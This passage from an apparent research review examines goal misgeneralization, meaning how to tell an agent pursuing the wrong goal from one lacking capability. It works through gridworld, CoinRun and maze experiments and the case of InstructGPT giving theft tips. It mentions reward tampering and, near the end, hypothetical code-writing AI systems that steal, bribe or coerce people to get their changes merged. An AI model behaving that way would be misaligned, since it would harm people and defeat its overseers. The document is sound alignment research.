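The case is weaker in Keys and Chests because the proxy is hard to define. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1, but nothing in the environment determines η. Collecting some keys also serves the true goal, since an agent needs them to open chests, and picking up several at once can save time later. The best order depends on the layout and the discount factor, so an agent that makes a detour for a key isn't necessarily pursuing the proxy.

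The researchers therefore counted the keys the agent carried. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent with more than three keys has more than it can use. But these levels have ten keys, and an agent wandering at random would probably pick up several of them while missing some of the chests. The count is therefore convincing evidence of competence only if it is well above what a random policy would carry.

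*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a measure that includes this kind of comparison. In the paper's Tree Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously, without separate training and test phases. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually cuts down all the trees, and its reward then stays near zero for a long time. From its reward alone, the agent might seem to have forgotten how to chop.

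To measure how strongly a policy went for trees, Shah's team ran it in a version of the environment where trees grew back immediately, and calculated its "affinity":

affinity = (policy return − random return) / (greedy return − random return),

where the greedy policy always goes for trees. This is a normalized score for the suspected goal of chopping as fast as possible. Around the time the forest collapsed, the agent had a clearly positive affinity even with only one to three trees left. Later, when it had learned to chop sustainably, its affinity was close to zero until there were at least seven trees. The earlier policy could still chop, so its low reward came from chopping too much.

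A proxy score can overstate or understate an agent's capability. Some goals are so easy that a broken agent achieves them. For example, the agent with flipped observations would get a perfect score for staying near the top of the map. *Goal Misgeneralization* guards against this by requiring a "non-trivial task" on which the model does nearly as well as possible, although it doesn't define "non-trivial". A competent agent will also score badly if the investigator guesses the wrong proxy, so a low score rules out one candidate goal but doesn't show a capability failure.

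Proxy scores also need to be broken down by level. If an agent misses the cheese in every level but reaches the corner in half of them, it may have pursued the corner in some levels and got stuck in the others.

### Comparing agents with devices

An investigator who doesn't want to guess a single proxy can ask whether the behaviour looks goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues do this with a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. Either an "agent" chose its actions to pursue some reward, or a "device" followed a fixed rule for responding to its observations, without pursuing anything.

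Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the method averages over them:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing reward R would produce the trajectory, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The priors η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) measure how plausible each reward and each device was before observing the trajectory. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment.

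The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid where a policy could move up, down, left or right. Each accessible square had one possible reward, which paid 1 for reaching that square. The agents headed for their goal but took a random step with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices observed only what was in the square ahead, such as a wall or an empty space, and responded with a fixed action, again with some randomness.

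The researchers scripted four kinds of trajectory rather than using a trained network. Each began at a random square. The first kind took the shortest path to the goal in its usual place, and the second took the shortest path to the goal in a new random place. The third imitated goal misgeneralization by taking the shortest path to the usual place after the goal had moved. The fourth imitated a capability failure by moving at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed a memorized path to the goal, which it then followed.

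| Trajectory | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust to a moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. If agents and devices are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is

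P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)),

where a and d are the table's two negative logarithms. For the misgeneralizing trajectory, a − d is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The agent explanation makes the trajectory about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation does, so the probability of an agent is almost exactly 1.

For the capability failure, a − d is 72 − 69 = 3, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The published value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.63, so rounding in the table could explain the gap. Random movement would also give a value of about 69, because any particular sequence of 50 random moves in four directions has probability 4⁻⁵⁰, and the negative logarithm of that is 69.3.

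The margin is much narrower here than in the other rows, probably because the set of agents includes some that nearly always act at random. Such an agent explains aimless wandering almost as well as a device does.

The method correctly separates the capability failure from the other three cases, but these cases were easy because policies that always take a shortest path are about as goal-directed as possible. Real agents are usually only partly goal-directed. The robust policy and the misgeneralizing one also both count as agents, so the investigator still needs the reward to tell them apart.

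The result also depends on which devices the method allows. Suppose a policy crosses an empty 20-by-20 room by moving right along one row to the far wall. Only one of the 400 possible goals explains this run well, but one in four devices moves right whenever the square ahead is empty. Since both explanations fit the steps equally well, the device explanation is roughly 100 times more probable. An investigator who took "device" to mean "incompetent" would wrongly diagnose a capability failure, even though the policy reached the wall without difficulty. A route that winds around obstacles to the same square would be much harder to explain with a simple device.

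Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and take a memorized route for agency. A policy that has memorized one route through a maze looks like an agent when it starts from the usual square, because the route leads efficiently to a particular place. Moving the start, as Langosco and colleagues did, shows whether the policy can reach that place by another route.

They acknowledge that the method is of limited practical use. Choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They note that p_agt(τ | R) could be estimated by training a new agent on each possible reward and seeing how often it produced the trajectory, but that this is intractable in practice. The division into agents and devices can also be too restrictive, for example for systems made up of several agents. For CoinRun and the other video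 games, they proposed a goal that fit each agent's behaviour, and they calculated the two probabilities only in the small grid.

### Tuning the agent to do the intended task

An agent that is clearly pursuing something may still be unable to do what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. It counts a model as capable of a task if tuning can get it to do the task well, and can do so quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. The paper defines a goal as a capability that the model displays without any tuning.

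The paper's simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive night flights.

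Alice's past choices don't reveal the mistake. In one of them, she picked a non-stop night flight costing 7 over two one-stop flights, a night flight costing 4 and a daytime flight costing 8. Her true weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, and the assistant's weights give 9, 1 and 3, so both rank her choice first. But given a new list of flights, the assistant books the one she would like least.

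If changing the three weights directly counts as quick tuning, the assistant is capable of booking the right flight, because someone could enter Alice's true weights. The failure is therefore goal misgeneralization. However, no choice of weights would make the assistant pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. If Alice wanted that trip, failing to book it would be a capability failure.

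Neural networks rarely have three interpretable weights, and the paper calls its definition of capability provisional. The anti-expert case shows how hard it can be to establish capability. Shah's team argue that the agent could in principle notice its mistake because it observes its own rewards, but it may not be able to use that information. In training, the expert always knew the right order, so the agent may never have learned to reject a partner's route and explore instead. The paper lists the agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, neither of which includes finding the order alone. Briefly training the agent with anti-experts would more directly test whether it meets the paper's criterion.

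The danger is that tuning may teach an agent a skill it didn't have. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps. If one of them learned to collect moved coins after another 2 million, it probably had most of the necessary skills already. If it needed another 100 million, it could have learned many of them during the tuning. The definition doesn't include a cutoff between these cases.

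Comparing the agent with one that learns from scratch helps only partly. An agent that can already run and jump will learn a new kind of jump faster than an untrained network, even if it couldn't do that jump before. An investigator can avoid this problem by leaving the doubtful skill out of the tuning. For example, they could tune the agent on levels where every coin is on the ground, then test it on levels where the coins are on high ledges. If it jumps up to get them, it could most likely make the jump before the tuning.

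Failed tuning is weaker evidence, because a different tuning method might still succeed. The agent might never reach a moved coin during tuning and so get no reward to learn from, or the investigator might use too few examples or a poor prompt.

Successful tuning also does not show that the agent was acting competently beforehand. The agent with flipped observations was stuck near the top of the map, but it might need only a little training to adapt and would then count as capable of the task. The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes this case only because it also requires the original behaviour to achieve some other goal, so an investigator who uses tuning still needs a proxy score or similar evidence that it did.

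### Where the two definitions disagree

The extra requirement means the two papers can classify the same failure differently. For example, a CoinRun agent might learn only to run and make short jumps, because training never required anything harder. In a new level, the coin is on a ledge that only a long jump can reach. The agent avoids every monster and runs to the wall, but it earns nothing and still can't reach the ledge after quick tuning.

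Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation fits the run better than the device explanation. The agent earned a low reward while competently pursuing another goal, and their definition doesn't require that it could have reached the coin. Under Rohin Shah and colleagues' definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, it is a capability failure because the agent couldn't do the intended task. They say their criterion more precisely identifies the cases that concern them.

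Both approaches have some merit. An agent that can't reach the coin would earn nothing even if the coin were its only goal, so its score in this level is weak evidence about its goal. But "capability failure" usually suggests an agent that is stuck or behaving erratically, and this one runs purposefully to the wrong place. If the designers assumed it was harmless because it had failed a capability test, they could overlook what it was doing. The agent with the anti-expert would pose the same problem if tuning showed that it couldn't find the order by itself. It would then count as a capability failure under the stricter definition, even though it was competently following its partner into repeated penalties.

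An investigator can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing levels where this particular agent, and not just a perfect player, can reach the coin. If the agent can make only short jumps, the investigator can put the coin on a low platform just off the route to the wall. An agent that has made the same jump many times to avoid monsters, but runs past the coin, has the wrong goal under either definition.

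## Identifying the pursued goal from partial evidence

An agent that runs past a coin it could easily have reached is pursuing something else, but the run alone doesn't show what. It might be heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or just moving right. Calling this goal misgeneralization requires at least one plausible goal that explains the behaviour, and usually several do.

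### Why the candidates need limits

Every policy maximizes some reward. One such reward gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise. A constant reward also works, because every policy earns the same return under it. If an investigator accepted rewards like these as goals, every low-scoring failure would count as goal misgeneralization and none as a capability failure.

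This problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the reward can remain unknown.

Representational unidentifiability comes from how we write rewards down. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. Four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an agent the same incentives as four states with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so we can treat these as one goal. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward in this category. No experiment can rule it out, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way the observer sees.

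Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when two rewards both explain the behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is also worth something and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no extra steps. An observer who can move the walls can find out which is true. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, as in their simulations, this choice implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

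Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment needs only a few experiments to recover the reward to a chosen precision, apart from the representational ambiguity. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But one environment is rarely enough. In 10-by-10 grids where the highest reward was 10, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 in their best estimates from a single maze.

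Langosco and colleagues point out that a similar ambiguity can produce goal misgeneralization when an agent doesn't encounter situations that distinguish between the possible goals until after training. An investigator can still build the situations that training lacked and watch what the agent does.

Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which a trained network may not do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't uniquely divide its policy into a reward and a method of planning, however many environments we observe. For example, an agent that runs to the wall could be a good planner that wants to reach the wall or a perfectly bad one that wants to avoid it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.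 Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that observations alone can't supply.

In the CoinRun case, most people would immediately reject the perfectly bad planner, but this assumes that the agent is competent. Evidence that the agent has kept its skills, such as a high proxy return, makes that assumption more reasonable. The training record narrows the candidate goals further, because pursuing the goal would have to have earned a high reward in training. The investigator should also be able to state the goal without listing the agent's actions, and should test it in levels that were not used to form the hypothesis.

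### To the right, or to the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to be at the end wall or to move right by letting it pass through the wall. An agent with the first goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Their agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. They conclude that its goal was to move right.

The experiment rules out a goal of staying at the wall, but not a goal of touching it once. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn what to do afterwards. An investigator could distinguish these two goals by starting the agent near the right side of a level and putting the end wall and the coin on the left.

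The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. They had trained the agent with an actor-critic method, in which the critic's estimates guide the training of the actor, the part that chooses actions. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

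The critic and the actor had learned different things, though. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent then went through. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay by the wall. The critic doesn't affect what the agent does after training, so the pursued goal has to be the one that fits the actor's choices. Looking inside a network can suggest candidate goals, but here it took a behavioural experiment to choose between them.

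Whether the agent's goal is "right" or "wall" doesn't change the verdict, because either goal explains why a competent agent would miss the coin. The difference matters if the designers want to predict what the agent will do next, for example in a level where the ground to the right of the wall is dangerous.

### Goals that are wrong by degree

Sometimes the candidate goals lie along a scale. In Monster Gridworld, an environment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

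Rohin Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes, then ran both for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on short episodes had little experience of a world without them. Trained agents have often destroyed every monster by the later part of a long episode, but the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Over the full 200 steps, it collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on long episodes.

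The intended goal is to prefer shields only when there are monsters, and the opposite extreme is to always prefer shields. Either goal would have done well in 25-step episodes, even though the agent ate some apples in training and was never rewarded for picking up a shield. Its behaviour in the long episodes fell somewhere between the two. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200, and after the monsters had gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as a random policy.

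Asking how much an agent like this values apples and shields is more useful than asking which of the two it wants. An investigator could estimate this with Amin and Singh's method of varying distances, by removing the monsters and placing an apple and a shield at different distances from the agent. If the agent goes five extra steps for a shield, it values shields more than an agent that goes only one extra step.

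Langosco and colleagues found another partly wrong goal in agents rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used its usual location as a guide unless the region was quite large. An agent might therefore head for the corner when the cheese is far away and for the cheese when it is close, so a test with only one cheese position could make either goal seem to explain all of the agent's behavior.

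### Colour, shape or a colour channel

A candidate goal can fit the results and still be too vague. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, which suggests that it had learned to look for something yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what caused this preference. They used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and drew the objects in pure colours. The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random policy, so it was easy to see which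 agents had remained competent.

Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line. Neither a goal of reaching yellow things nor a goal of reaching lines can explain both results.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agents receive images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the red channel will detect a yellow gem but may miss a green line. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both, and they think these are the agents that chose the green line.

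The researchers checked this idea with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choices between those lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. That is good evidence for the channel explanation, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The researchers also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful, and expected the misgeneralization to disappear. Instead, these agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

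The verdict is the same whether the agent is following "yellow" or "bright in the green channel". But they lead to different predictions for a green line, and a person choosing candidate goals would probably think only of "yellow".

In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An investigator who identifies one agent's goal therefore can't assume that another agent trained the same way shares it.

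### When the system lacks information

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a problem with the original maze. The game drew each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank it to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line vanished completely in about half, while the gem vanished in only about 20 percent. When the agent couldn't see the line, its behavior didn't show whether it would have preferred the line, so the 89 percent figure is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than it appears. The preference for the gem persisted in the simplified mazes, where both objects were always visible.

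To check whether an agent can perceive an object, an investigator can make it the only object in the maze and measure how quickly the agent reaches it. The investigator should compare the result with a run in which the object is invisible, because an agent that searches well may reach the object quickly without perceiving it. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents needed only 38 steps on average to reach an object when both objects were invisible, far fewer than a random policy needed.

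Missing information can also make the reference score misleading. Suppose a maze ends in two closed boxes, and the agent can open only one. A coin worth 10 was always in the left box in training, but in the test it is equally likely to be in either. The agent always opens the left box and averages 5. No policy that sees only closed boxes can average more than that, but a reference program with access to the game's data would average 10, making the agent look as though it has the wrong goal. A fair reference policy has to receive the same observations as the agent, and the agent scores as well as the best such policy.

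The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* excludes this case because it requires the model to be capable of the intended task, and no amount of tuning could teach the agent to tell two identical boxes apart. An agent that receives the information but doesn't use it is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognize the coin elsewhere, even when it is in the image. If "pursued goal" means only the goal that best predicts behaviour, this agent is still pursuing the end of the level. But it would be wrong to infer that it had recognized the coin and decided against it.

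### Wrong goal or wrong belief

A system can also have all the information it needs and draw the wrong conclusion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. They correctly report that a player was onside, but he ignores them and disallows the goal. A referee who wanted the scoring team to lose would make the same call. Showing both referees a replay they trust would distinguish them, because only the mistaken referee would have a reason to change his decision.

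The paper defines a related problem, goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another objective, and S the set of conditions that training covered. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in S. Suppose the environment is ambiguous in this way and, under some conditions outside S, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. The paper proves that if a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could produce one that pursues Ũ in new conditions. The proof does not show that this is likely.

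The two-box example fits this definition. U is 1 if the agent gets the coin, and Ũ is 1 if it opens the left box. The coin was always on the left in training, so opening the left box was the best policy for both. Moving the coin to the right box and letting the agent see it there would distinguish the two objectives, provided the agent has accurate beliefs.

But the definition doesn't cover false beliefs. Suppose the boxes stay closed and a lamp lights up above whichever one contains the coin. In training, the coin and the lit lamp were always on the left. Now both are on the right, and the agent walks to the left box, opens it and scores 0. This behavior fits the goal of opening the left box, but it fits equally well with the goal of getting the coin and a belief that the coin is always on the left, whatever the lamp does.

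The investigator can distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal by changing only what the agent knows. The investigator opens the lids so that the agent can see the coin in the right-hand box before it chooses. If it goes right, the earlier failure came from a false belief. If it still goes left, a wrong goal is more likely, provided that the agent can recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. The investigator can test that ability by leaving a coin on the floor of a maze without boxes and seeing whether the agent goes straight to it.

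The behavior of the agent that followed the anti-expert is ambiguous in the same way. Its goal may have been to follow its partner, or it may have been to reach the correct spheres, with the partner as a guide. One could pair the agent with an expert long enough for it to learn the order, then replace the expert with an anti-expert in the same episode. If the agent abandoned a sequence that had just earned rewards and followed the new partner instead, that would be much stronger evidence that its goal was to follow.

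Some false beliefs can survive even perfect performance in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works for its training patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything the AI could have observed in training but disagree about the new patients. Their equations imply these rates of good outcomes:

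| Patients and model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, true model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, alternative model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned the alternative model would give the new patients treatment 0. Only 20 percent of them would do well, compared with 80 percent under treatment 1. To an investigator, this would look like a competent system with a low score, which is the usual sign of goal misgeneralization, even though the AI was pursuing the goal its designers had specified. Telling the AI the results for some patients on the second drug would show whether it had the wrong goal or only a wrong belief, since an AI with the right goal should switch treatments. The investigator should supply those results as information and not as a reward, because further training could change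 the AI's goal as well as its beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues study how much an observer can predict from behaviour alone. They show that observing a system in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have, while uncertainty about its goal widens the range again. They measure how much more the AI values treatment 1 than treatment 0 for the new patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer who knows that the AI wants good outcomes can infer from its training behaviour that this value is at least −0.4. If the AI may have some unknown proxy goal, the value could be as low as −1, so the observer learns nothing from its behaviour about which treatment it will choose. If the observer can assume that the proxy counts at least 90 percent of good outcomes as good, the lower limit is −0.64.

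Other researchers have tried to estimate beliefs directly. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) explains people's apparent mistakes as sensible actions based on false beliefs about how their actions affect the environment. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this approach modelled people's intentions more accurately. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovered the internal model of an agent foraging for rewards. The method can also detect false beliefs, but it assumes that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs, and it can find only beliefs that the investigator has included among the possibilities. Neither condition is easy to guarantee for a neural network in a setting it has never encountered.

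### Which goals training tends to produce

Many goals can fit the same behaviour, so it helps to know which ones a given course of training is likely to produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studied this with agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. Its main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

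They wanted to know whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. In their model, the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)).

If two objects have the same score, the agent should choose each half the time, and if one object's score is higher by 1, the agent should choose it about 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data were tested on the rest, where they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects consistently, so this accuracy is encouraging for anyone trying to identify a goal from a limited number of tests.

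Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black the weakest. The two experiments used different mazes, objects and image sizes, so they don't establish whether agents in general favour colour or shape.

Features of the first object also often remained attractive to agents after the second training stage, even if the second object didn't have them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross would tend to value red more, and crosses less, than if the first object had shared nothing with the second. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

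The researchers used these patterns to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents the agent with a few variables and simulates how training on each object would change them. It predicted preferences well, including for types of training sequence not used to fit it. So far, this works for small networks in simple mazes, but a similar model could give an investigator a list of likely goals before testing begins.

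Training in stages may also involve more than one specified objective. Suppose an agent trains to reach a red diamond, then a blue cross, and later chooses the diamond when a maze contains both. This choice would score low under the second stage's reward and high under the first's. The investigator needs to calculate both scores, because the apparently wrong goal may be one the designers rewarded earlier.

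## When the training reward cannot be evaluated in the new setting

Scoring an agent under the rewards from two stages of training is easy when each reward is a few lines of code about coloured shapes. It is rarely that easy with large language models. Their reward may have come from people who never judged anything like the new behaviour, or from a reward model that the developer keeps private. The investigator then has to find a substitute for the missing score, and the conclusion can depend on which substitute they choose.

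### Why the score may be missing

Reward code can refer to things that the new setting lacks. Suppose an engineer trains a robot arm in a simulator and rewards it for bringing its gripper close to a block. The simulator stores the distance between them as a number. In a real workshop, an investigator could measure that distance with a camera and get nearly the same score. But measurement can't settle how to apply the CoinRun reward to a game that has gems but no coins. Someone would first have to decide what the reward covers, as in the maze without a yellow line.

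People can judge almost anything, so a reward based on human ratings is seldom undefined in a new setting. But if nobody has rated anything like the new behaviour, the investigator has to predict the ratings or collect them. A reward model returns a score for any input, however unfamiliar, but the score alone doesn't show whether a person would have given a similar one. Outside evaluators may not have access to the reward model, the ratings or the raters' instructions.

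The system may also have altered the scoring, which Ngo calls reward tampering and treats as a separate category. For example, an agent that earns 10 per coin might overwrite the memory that holds its total, so that the log shows a reward of 1,000 while a clean copy of the reward code gives the same trajectory 0. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo doubts that tampering explains how policies acquire bad goals, because it is so complicated that a policy would probably attempt it only if it were already misaligned.

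An investigator who finds tampering should look at what the agent did before the tampering for evidence of its goal. It also matters whether the score was inflated during training, when it would have helped shape the policy, or afterwards, when it would have changed only the log.

### InstructGPT's advice on stealing

The best-known case of a missing human rating involves InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it replied that no method was guaranteed, then gave tips that included bribing or threatening an employee. OpenAI wanted its models to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and its written definition of "harmless" ruled out promoting illegal activity.

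This looks like goal misgeneralization, and *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests how it could have happened. InstructGPT probably trained mostly on innocuous questions. A model that answers every question informatively does just as well on those as one that gives informative answers only to harmless questions.

The difficulty lies in how OpenAI collected its ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked several answers to each prompt. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what it really cared about. The researchers postponed the difficult design decisions needed to train the model to refuse some requests.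 The contractors may therefore have preferred the tips to a refusal, which would make this a specification failure.

The instructions printed in the paper are the ones for the final evaluations, and the training instructions changed over the course of the project. An investigator who applied the printed version might well give the tips a low score and diagnose goal misgeneralization from instructions that were never used in training.

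Rohin Shah and his colleagues asked one of the InstructGPT authors what the ratings would have been. The author guessed that they were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. That is plausible, since the training labellers agreed only about 73 percent of the time across all kinds of prompts. OpenAI had also selected them partly for their ability to spot sensitive material, then told them to put helpfulness first. But the training data can't easily confirm the guess, because OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

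Shah's team proposed settling the matter by asking how the labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If they would have preferred the refusal, the tips are a case of goal misgeneralization; otherwise, they are specification gaming. A rating of the tips alone is not enough, because a labeller who gave them 3 out of 7 might have given a refusal 2.

This counterfactual treats the labellers' judgement as the specified objective. In the reinforcement learning stage, however, the reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on their rankings. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy π received

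r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term, with β set to 0.02, penalized the policy for drifting too far from where it started. If OpenAI still has the reward model, it can score both the tips and a refusal without asking anyone.

The reward model might score the tips higher even though the labellers would have preferred a refusal. In that case the policy acted in line with its reward model, which is a specification failure, and the reward model generalized badly from the rankings. An investigator who consulted only the labellers would have concluded that the policy misgeneralized. Investigators should therefore state which objective they used to score the behaviour.

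OpenAI's researchers suggested causes for two other mistakes by InstructGPT. The model hedged too much, for instance by declining to predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspected that this came partly from telling labellers to reward epistemic humility. The model also tended to accept false premises, and discussed why it might be important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected that this happened because the training prompts contained few false premises. If they were right, the hedging is a specification failure. The answer about socks may be goal misgeneralization, but showing this would require finding out how the labellers would have rated it and whether the model could recognize the false premise.

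### Polling the raters

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer in OpenAI's position brings back 20 of its original raters and gives them the instructions they had during training. Each rater compares the tips on stealing with a polite refusal. Twelve prefer the refusal and eight the tips.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all such raters who would prefer the refusal is about 39 to 78 percent. This range includes 50 percent, so we can't tell which answer most of them would prefer. If 60 out of 100 raters had preferred the refusal, the interval would have been about 50.2 to 69.1 percent, just enough to conclude that a majority would prefer it.

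Even then, the objective would discourage the tips only weakly. InstructGPT's reward model was trained to make the difference between two answers' scores equal the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. If 60 percent of labellers prefer the refusal, the ideal difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 90 percent prefer it, the difference is about 2.2. An investigator should report the size of the difference as well as its direction, because a fairly small error in the reward model could reverse a difference of 0.41.

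The instructions can matter more than the number of raters. Suppose the developer mistakenly gives the 20 raters its final-evaluation instructions, and 18 prefer the refusal. The interval of about 70 to 97 percent shows a clear preference for the refusal, but under instructions that weren't used to train the model.

A single prompt is also too little evidence to judge the model's goal. The same raters might prefer a refusal to a question about stealing but an answer to one about picking a lock. The developer should choose a range of harmful prompts before collecting any ratings and include some that raters are likely to disagree about.

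### Useful code or merged code

More raters don't help if the investigator doesn't know what to ask them. A story in *Goal Misgeneralization* raises this problem. A company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers compare the proposals and merge the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once it is capable enough, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve whatever it submits.

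Rohin Shah later used a shorter version in an informal quiz for more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In his first scenario, the system is rewarded when programmers merge a pull request, which they do if they find it useful. Their judgement is always correct during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment, which corresponds to specification failure.

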